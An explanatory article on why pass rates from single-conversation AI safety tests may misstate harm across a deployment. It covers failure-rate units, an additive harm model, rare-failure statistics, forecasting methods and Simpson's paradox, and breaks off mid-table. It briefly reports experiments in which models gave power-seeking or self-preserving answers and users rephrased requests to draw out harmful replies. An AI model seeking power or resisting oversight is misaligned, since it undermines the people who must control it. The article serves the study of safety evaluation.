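# Why safe behavior in single interactions may not add up to safe deployment

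## What safety tests measure, and when their results add up

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways that its developer, or someone else, has defined as harmful. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, evaluators usually grade one response or one conversation at a time and report the share that fail. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and researchers publish benchmarks, sets of test questions that anyone can use to compare models. But people mostly worry about the harm a system does over its whole deployment, meaning all use of the released system over some period, perhaps by hundreds of millions of people, including its effects on people who never use it. Calculating that harm from graded conversations gives the right answer only if several assumptions hold.

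### How a per-conversation evaluation works

The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts, such as a few hundred differently worded requests for help with self-harm. A grader, which may be a human expert or another language model working from written criteria, labels each answer as acceptable or not, and the pass rate is the share of answers labeled acceptable. Developers usually test harmless prompts on similar subjects too, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. For single messages, Anthropic's report on the model Claude Opus 5 gives both a harmless response rate on harmful requests and an over-refusal rate on benign ones.

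Other tests cover a whole conversation. In December 2025 Anthropic described how it grades longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The criteria include whether Claude asks clarifying questions and whether it offers resources without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 56%.

How a model's safety compares with that of other models can depend on whether the tests use single messages or whole conversations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations.

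### The unit of a failure rate

A failure rate is the share of units in which a defined unwanted behavior occurs. The smallest unit is the turn, which is one user message and the response to it. A conversation is a sequence of turns in one session. Evaluators can also count users, user-weeks (one person's use of the system in one week), groups such as schools and countries, or the whole population. The same events can give rates that differ several-fold depending on the unit chosen.

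The same is true of any rate that describes a deployment, such as how often users show signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has estimates of this for ChatGPT, by weekly users and by messages:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
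| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

Both columns can be true at once because people send many messages a week and only some of them carry the sign. If the users who show a sign send $k$ such messages a week on average, and the average user sends $m$ messages of any kind, then

$$\text{share of messages} = \text{share of users} \times \frac{k}{m}$$

For psychosis and mania, $k/m$ is about one seventh. If the average user sent 35 messages a week (an invented figure), a person showing these signs would have sent about five messages showing them. The ratio is rough because the published percentages have only one or two digits.

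The two figures in the suicide row differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure counts explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation. Using the narrower definition for both could only lower the share of messages, so the gap between the shares of users and messages is probably wider than threefold.

The technology news site The Decoder calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people every week. This is the number of people with whom a dangerous situation comes up, not the number to whom ChatGPT then responds badly. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI published only the change in the rate of bad responses, an estimated fall of 65% for suicide and self-harm, and not the rate itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026)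 contains new test results but no new estimates of prevalence.

Signs this rare are also hard to count. OpenAI points out that a detector that catches a useful share of the true cases will also raise some false alarms. If 0.01% of messages contain such signs, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 will raise about as many false alarms as there are true cases.

### Behavior and outcomes

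All the rates so far describe text, either what a user wrote or what the model answered. They don't measure outcomes, which are what happens to a person or a group, such as a change in skill, belief or health. For example, Anthropic found that users typically express more positive feelings as a coaching, counseling or companionship conversation with Claude goes on. This finding describes users' language within one session, and the same users could feel better or worse a month later.

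Researchers have been asking for tests of outcomes for some years. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its systemic impact once many people have adopted it. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the model produces false statements, an interaction test measures whether users come to believe them, and a systemic test measures effects such as a decline in public trust. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations of the time concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

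Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, focused on the interaction layer. They argued that harms such as emotional dependence and overreliance develop through repeated use, so an evaluator should write down a causal path from a model behavior to an effect on the person, then measure the effect. The effect may be on what people think and feel, what they do, or the quality of the work they produce with the model. Controlled studies with participants can establish causes but are expensive and somewhat artificial. Real chat logs are realistic and plentiful, but it is hard to infer causes from them and outsiders can rarely get them. Ibrahim and colleagues add that once an experiment has tied a particular behavior to a particular effect, evaluators can return to cheaper tests that look for the behavior alone.

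### The additive model

Anyone who reads a pass rate as a measure of how safe a deployment will be relies, knowingly or not, on an additive model. It equates the harm of a deployment with the sum, over conversations, of the probability of failure times the harm per failure. With the conversations sorted into groups $g$ by kind of user and task,

$$H = N \sum_g w_g \, p_g \, s_g$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $w_g$ the share of them that belong to group $g$, $p_g$ the failure rate in that group and $s_g$ the average harm per failure. The shares $w_g$ together make up the traffic mix.

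As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has one million conversations in a month. One unit of harm is the harm done by one bad answer to an everyday request.

| Kind of conversation | Share | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Failures | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Health questions | 9.9% | 1% | 5 | 990 | 4,950 |
| Personal crises | 0.1% | 5% | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
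| All | 100% | 0.194% | | 1,940 | 10,850 |

Crisis conversations account for under 3% of the failures but 46% of the harm. An update that removed all 50 of those failures would nearly halve the harm, while raising the overall pass rate only from 99.806% to 99.811%.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, work through several calculations of this kind with real inputs. In one they multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful benchmark requests by how often each category turns up in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of the requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rates differ by a factor of seven. After multiplication by prevalence, the expected frequencies are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.0 × 10⁻³ per query, a factor of about 800. (The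 paper prints 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

The second example measures harm in money. A platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and 1% of them are attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Based on its copyright benchmark result, the model fails on 0.6% of those attempts. Of the resulting infringements, 0.2% lead to litigation, at about 31,600 dollars each. Even with this low failure rate, the expected cost is roughly 14,000 dollars a year.

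The potential harm from a model can depend mainly on how many conversations it has. For scenarios in which an American teenager has attempted suicide, Yu and colleagues found the same rate of substandard answers, 12.5%, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times greater, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They estimated exposure from assumed usage and did not observe the harm itself.

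Most published benchmarks do not supply the inputs the formula needs. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, 79% use a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure, and 68% rely on isolated single turns. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, which the formula represents as $s_g$, and 14 of those 36 have a principled justification for the levels. About 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically through a disclaimer, but they usually report a single figure without a confidence interval.

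The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise reading the exact counts as indicative. Their percentages weight all benchmarks equally, however widely they are used. Developers' internal tests, such as Anthropic's multi-turn scenarios, can also be more elaborate than the average published benchmark. Even so, the lack of a severity scale is a serious gap for anyone who wants to compute $H$. In the invented example above, setting every $s_g$ to 1 would have made crisis conversations look like the least important group.

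### The five assumptions

Even with every term filled in, the sum equals the harm of the deployment only under five assumptions.

1. The evaluator knows the rates that matter precisely enough. Suppose the 5% failure rate for crisis conversations in the example came from five failures in 100 test prompts. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 2% to 11%, and the harm from this group alone from roughly 2,000 to 11,000 units. Ten thousand more prompts about everyday tasks would do nothing to narrow that range.

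2. The test cases match the traffic mix, both in the proportions between groups and in what people within each group actually send. OpenAI deliberately fills its tests with cases likely to provoke a bad response, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. One therefore cannot take the 9% failure rate on its suicide and self-harm test and multiply it by 1.2 million people. Relative improvements carry over better, though unevenly. On the test for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, against an estimated 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance the drops were 94% and about 80%, and for suicide and self-harm 61% and 65%. Reweighting test results to the real traffic mix repairs part of the mismatch. The tested system also has to be the one that people use: Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on the claude.ai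 website, where a system prompt, a standing text placed ahead of every conversation, contains safety instructions.

3. The harm of a conversation does not depend on the same user's other conversations. OpenAI describes how this can fail. One conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent, and a later one contains a request that looks benign to anyone who has not seen the first. A grader with only the second conversation would pass it. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations in rare high-risk cases. On difficult tests that span several conversations, it reports that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Ibrahim and colleagues give a slower example, a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard test while the student's dependence on the companion grows.

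4. The harm of a conversation does not depend on what other people or AI agents do. Statisticians use the word interference for cases in which one person's exposure changes another person's outcome. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user trusts a model's biased judgment and makes a discriminatory hiring decision, so the harm falls on an applicant who never touched the system. The additive model can cope with that much, since the evaluator can count the applicant's loss in $s_g$. It breaks down when the size of the loss depends on how many others use the system. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, unless the other employers rely on the same model.

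5. A graded failure corresponds to real harm, and a pass to its absence. Graders disagree even about the label: the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of language model benchmarks, roughly half of them test abstract notions such as "harmlessness" without a clear and uncontested definition. And a consistent label may still track harm poorly. Yu and colleagues note that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve its users' exposure to harm. The errors run both ways, since a grader can fail an answer that no one would ever have acted on, and can pass a warm, sensible reply to a person who, because of many such replies, puts off seeing a doctor.

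## Rare failures and the number of conversations

The first of the five assumptions, that the evaluator knows the failure rates precisely enough, is hardest to meet when failures are rare. Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A failure that never appears in testing can therefore happen thousands of times after release.

### What a clean test rules out

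Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that a test of $n$ conversations comes out clean, with no failures at all, is $(1-p)^n$. A clean test does not reveal $p$, but the evaluator can rule out values so high that a clean result would have been unlikely. With the usual cutoff of 5%, the highest value that survives solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

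Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the 95% upper bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

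If a chatbot completes 1,000 test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail about 30,000 times in 10 million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million test conversations without a failure, and even that result would be consistent with 10 failures in 10 million conversations.

The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. An evaluator who used $3/n$ for every group of conversations in the additive model would get a total far more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires.

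Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance that a model with a known failure rate would get a clean result on tests of several sizes. The smallest test in the table below, 520 prompts, is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 prompts is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
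|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing benchmarks are quite good at catching a model that fails once in 100 prompts, but a model that fails once in 10,000 would pass most of them.

These figures assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families of near-copies. With $m$ prompts per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between results within a family, $n$ prompts provide roughly as much information as $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If each family has 10 prompts and the correlation is 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.6%. The bound is also higher if the grader misses some failures.

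The rule requires $n$, which developers often leave out. Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator in nine public documents from frontier developers. Even a published count may not be the right $n$. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that developers had reported. OpenAI's count came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's was a number of tasks, each attempted 30 times, so neither is a number of independent trials. A "0%" published without counts is worse still, because it may have been rounded.

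The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator fixes $n$ in advance and treats all failures alike. In practice, developers find a failure, fix it and keep testing, and they worry about the kinds of failure they haven't seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare estimating the chance of a new kind of failure to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. Their algorithm updates an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. But it limits only the probability of a new kind of failure, not its severity, so a developer could stop at a bound of one in 1,000 with the worst kind still undiscovered.

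### How many failures, and whether there will be any

If a model fails with probability $p$ and has $N$ conversations, the expected number of failures is $Np$. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}$$

For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

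The expected number of failures, $Np$, and the chance of at least one failure are nearly equal when $Np$ is small but diverge as it grows. They are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has this error in a footnote, which equates an expected count of one with the chance of at least one failure, when that chance is actually about 63%.

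For common harms of moderate severity, such as bad advice about a household repair, the relevant measure is the expected number of failures, which is the quantity in the additive model. Some failures will certainly occur, each adds a little harm, and halving $p$ halves the total.

For catastrophic failures, such as an answer that gives someone decisive help with a mass-casualty attack, the important measure is the chance of at least one. Halving the failure rate $p$ can leave that chance almost unchanged. Over 10 million conversations, reducing $p$ from one in a million to one in two million halves the expected number of failures from 10 to 5, but the chance of at least one is still above 99%.

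To get that chance below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in a billion. Showing this by direct testing would take about 3 billion clean trials, or 300 times as many conversations as the deployment itself. In general, to show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in $N$ conversations is below some small $q$, an evaluator needs about $3N/q$ clean trials. This is always many times the number of conversations in the deployment, so direct testing before release is impractical for large deployments.

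### Forecasting from near misses

Recording only whether a model passed or failed in a conversation leaves out how likely it was to fail. A model that refuses a request may have been certain to refuse, or it may comply once in every 500 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce different responses. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of $n$ queries:

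- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It counts queries that produce the behavior routinely.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior when the model answers each query once. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, this is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, the earlier formula with a different $p$ for each query.

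All three depend mainly on the few most dangerous queries, and a small test set probably doesn't contain them. The forecast extrapolates from the most dangerous queries that it does contain, in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
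4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail comes to resemble that of the Gumbel distribution, which is approximately straight on this scale. This is why the method is called the Gumbel-tail method.

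The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet a deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces the behavior about one time in ten.

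Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous topics, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for harmful information. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true value for four Claude models. As a baseline they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

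| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Underestimating the worst-query risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated it in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%.

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 1.7 average, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, which would mean the method is usually decent but occasionally very wrong.

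Most of these experiments measured elicitation probability as the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. A smaller experiment used 100 to 500 real responses per query, sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the smallest probability that so few samples could register was one in 500, which leaves less room for large errors. The method also did well outside misuse, in forecasts of how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

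### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Step 1 takes an enormous number of samples if the small probability is estimated directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs. But failures are often concentrated in a few inputs. On one template for arithmetic problems, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7.

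Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The evaluator draws failure-prone inputs more often than they would naturally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate, so a failure on an input drawn 100 times too often counts as one hundredth of a failure. For one model and template, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling.

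Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to responses. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of a model and reweight the results to estimate the original's failure probability, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show that sampling one response per request misses many failures. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

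That method needs access to a model's internals, but the one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only its responses. It splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce an answer above some length, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, then one in 1,000 prompts produces an extreme answer, and the evaluator never has to estimate a probability below 10%. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method could estimate the probability of runaway answers, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the prompts come from a mathematical construction rather than from users, Eshra and colleagues present the results as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment.

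### Where the forecasts break

The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from a line through ten points, so its forecasts depend on how good those points are. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real chatbot prompts that the dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. With test sets of 44 prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test sets were small and the behavior was narrow, but the errors understated the risk.

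Their analysis suggests why Jones and colleagues saw mostly overestimates. When the tail is straight, random variation among the top ten scores tends to push the forecast too high. Underestimates arise when the tail bends upward, or when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic in the same way, so their test sets were less likely to miss a whole kind of query.

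Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. An earlier version without safeguards improved the forecast too, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%, so a more accurate forecast does not guarantee a safer model.

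The queries a model receives may also change after release. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the rule of three depends on the same assumption. Kaur points out that without some assumption of this kind, a test with no failures places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment, because every failure might lie among queries that the test never draws. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail, so checking that the two sets of queries look alike on average doesn't help much.

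Adaptive users are a harder problem because they search for rare failures. A user who is refused can ask again, and if each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of eliciting at least one. Users can also rephrase. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt to trick the target model, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the worst rewording raised that chance from about one in 7 million to one in 700. Jones and colleagues simulated only users who do not adapt.

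Finally, their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones extends the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

### Do single-response tests suffice for catastrophic outputs?

One might object that a single response is the right unit to test for catastrophic outputs, because one answer can do the damage without anything building up over months. Requests for such outputs are also rare, so the relevant $N$ is the number of serious attempts, not the number of conversations.

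Both points are correct and justify keeping these tests. A single reproducible failure proves that the model can produce the output, and no number of clean results can disprove this. An attempt by a skilled attacker also reveals far more than a prompt from a fixed list. In an example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign (an organized effort to make the model fail) would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts that test for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Sampling ordinary traffic cannot replace this work, because it can miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

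A model can pass a small test without a failure and still be likely to fail in deployment, even when attempts to make it misbehave are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a serious attempt, so that 10 million conversations contain 1,000 of them. If the model passes a test of 520 representative prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.57%. At that rate, the deployment would see between five and six failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99.7%. To show that this chance is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure, made by people as persistent as the real attackers.

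Kaur uses this kind of arithmetic to set a practical limit on testing. For failure rates below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds in favor of a rate half as high. Kaur argues that in that range developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and base the case for safety on other kinds of evidence.

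## How the mix of users and tasks changes the result

The second of the five assumptions, that the test cases match the traffic mix, can be false even when the evaluator knows every failure rate exactly. A model can become safer on every kind of task and still fail more often in deployment if people start bringing it harder tasks.

### A better model with more failures

Suppose people use a chatbot for everyday tasks and for personal advice. The developer replaces the old model with one that fails a fifth less often on both. Over the same period, personal advice grows from 10% to 30% of conversations. With invented numbers:

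| Kind of conversation | Old share | Old failure rate | New share | New failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 90% | 0.10% | 70% | 0.08% |
| Personal advice | 10% | 1.0% | 30% | 0.8% |
| All | 100% | 0.19% | 100% | 0.296% |

The overall failure rate is the average of the two group rates, weighted by each group's share of conversations. For the old model it is 0.9 × 0.10% + 0.1 × 1.0% = 0.19%, and for the new one it is 0.7 × 0.08% + 0.3 × 0.8% = 0.296%. Out of every million conversations, 2,960 fail with the new model, compared with 1,900 with the old one.

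The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a change into two parts in 1955. Write $w_g$ and $p_g$ for the old share and failure rate of group $g$, and $w'_g$ and $p'_g$ for the new ones. Then the change in the overall rate is

$$\sum_g \frac{w_g + w'_g}{2}\,(p'_g - p_g) \;+\; \sum_g \frac{p_g + p'_g}{2}\,(w'_g - w_g)$$

The first sum is the rate effect, the part of the change due to the model failing more or less often within each group. It is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.056 percentage points. The second sum is the mix effect, the part due to the change in what people ask. It is −0.2 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.162 points. Together they give the observed rise of 0.106 points.

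The better model lowers the rate by 0.038 points when the results are weighted by the old mix, and by 0.074 points when they are weighted by the new mix. The choice between the two mixes is arbitrary. Kitagawa's formula avoids it by averaging them, so its rate effect is halfway between the two figures.

The same formula works for harm, with $p_g s_g$ from the additive model in place of $p_g$. If a failure in personal advice does five times as much harm as one in an everyday task, the harm per million conversations rises from 5,900 units to 12,560.

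A developer who watched only the overall failure rate might withdraw the new model. That would be a mistake if people kept asking for as much advice, because the old model would fail in 0.37% of conversations with the new mix of tasks.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. In the example, the variables are model version and failure, and the subpopulations are the kinds of task. The new model fails at a higher rate overall but at a lower rate on each kind of task.

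Simpson's paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper. In his medical example, half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated ones, so the treatment looked useless. But treated patients recovered at a higher rate than untreated ones among both men (8 of 13 compared with 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 compared with 2 of 5). The overall rates were equal because women, who recovered less often with or without the treatment, made up most of the treated group but a minority of the untreated one.

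Others noticed the effect before Simpson. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces it to papers by Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, which described associations that vanish when groups are combined or separated. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described a full reversal in 1934, and Colin Blyth called it a paradox in 1972.

In early Covid-19 data, a larger share of people with confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Someone who concluded from the national figures that a patient of a given age was safer in China would be committing an ecological fallacy, which is an inference about individuals from a relationship among groups.

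A reversal cannot happen if both models handle the same mix of conversations. It also cannot happen if the better model's highest group failure rate is below the other model's lowest, because an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates. The new chatbot does not meet that second condition, because it fails on 0.8% of advice requests, while the old one failed on 0.10% of everyday tasks. The new chatbot's overall failure rate exceeds the old one's 0.19% once advice makes up more than about 15% of its conversations.

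The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which reversals appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. But traffic does not change at random, and a shift in the mix can mislead without causing a reversal. If advice had grown only from 10% to 13% of conversations, the overall rate would have fallen by about 9%, less than half the improvement on each task.

### When to use the combined figures

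The reason the mix changed determines whether to use the combined or the separate figures. Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, illustrates the problem with an invented drug trial. Overall, 50% of patients who take the drug recover, against 40% of those who don't. Among men, 60% recover with the drug and 70% without it. Among women, 20% recover with it and 30% without it. If we took these figures at face value, the drug would help people overall but harm both men and women.

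Pearl argues that people are right to find this absurd. He proves that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, and does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups, it must also make the outcome more likely in the whole population. Taking the drug does not change anyone's sex, so the separate figures for men and women are correct, and nobody should take the drug. It looked helpful in the combined figures only because men, who recover more often anyway, were also more likely to take it.

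Releasing a model is different because it can change what people ask. If the new chatbot gives noticeably better advice, people may bring it more of their personal problems. The condition in Pearl's theorem then fails, and the release can actually raise the overall failure rate while lowering the rate on every task.

Pearl's back-door criterion gives a general rule for choosing between the figures. To estimate the effect of $X$ on $Y$, an analyst should separate the data by a third variable if that variable is not an effect of $X$ and separating by it blocks every path through which something other than $X$'s own influence links the two. Applied to the chatbot, the rule gives different answers in two situations:

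- The developer sends difficult conversations to the new model and easy ones to the old. The kind of task then influences both which model answers and whether it fails, so it is a confounder. The combined figures would blame the new model for its harder work, and the analyst should compare the models task by task.
- The new model attracts requests for advice. The kind of task is now a mediator, a step on the way from the release to the failures. Separating the data by task would remove part of the effect, so the analyst should use the combined figures to estimate what the release did to the overall failure rate.

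The same table of conversations and failures could result whether the new model changed what users ask or something else did, so no statistical test on the table can distinguish the two. The developer can distinguish them with an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new model over the same weeks. Any lasting difference in what the two groups ask is then an effect of the model. If both groups ask for more advice, the cause is something else, perhaps the season or news coverage.

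Both sets of figures can be correct, because they answer different questions. A user deciding which model to ask for advice needs the task-by-task rates, while a safety team deciding how many failures to prepare for needs the combined rate. *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference* (2021) faults Pearl for overlooking that both could be right, depending on the context. Pearl does consider the possibility that neither is. Suppose people in distress tend to choose the new model and are more likely to get a bad answer whatever they ask about. Separating the conversations by task would not remove the effect of their distress from the comparison. The 2021 paper replies that the literature contains no known example in which both sets of figures are wrong, but this gives little assurance to a developer who knows almost nothing about the users.

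A higher overall failure rate also does not prove that people are worse off. Some of the people newly asking the model for advice might otherwise have gotten worse advice from a search engine or a friend.

### Reweighting test results to real traffic

Test sets rarely have the same mix as real traffic, but an evaluator can correct for this with standardization. The standardized failure rate is

$$P_{\text{std}} = \sum_g w_g^{\text{traffic}} \; p_g^{\text{test}}$$

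where $w_g^{\text{traffic}}$ is group $g$'s share of real conversations and $p_g^{\text{test}}$ the failure rate on the test cases for that group. For the two chatbot models, it gives:

| Everyday tasks / personal advice | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
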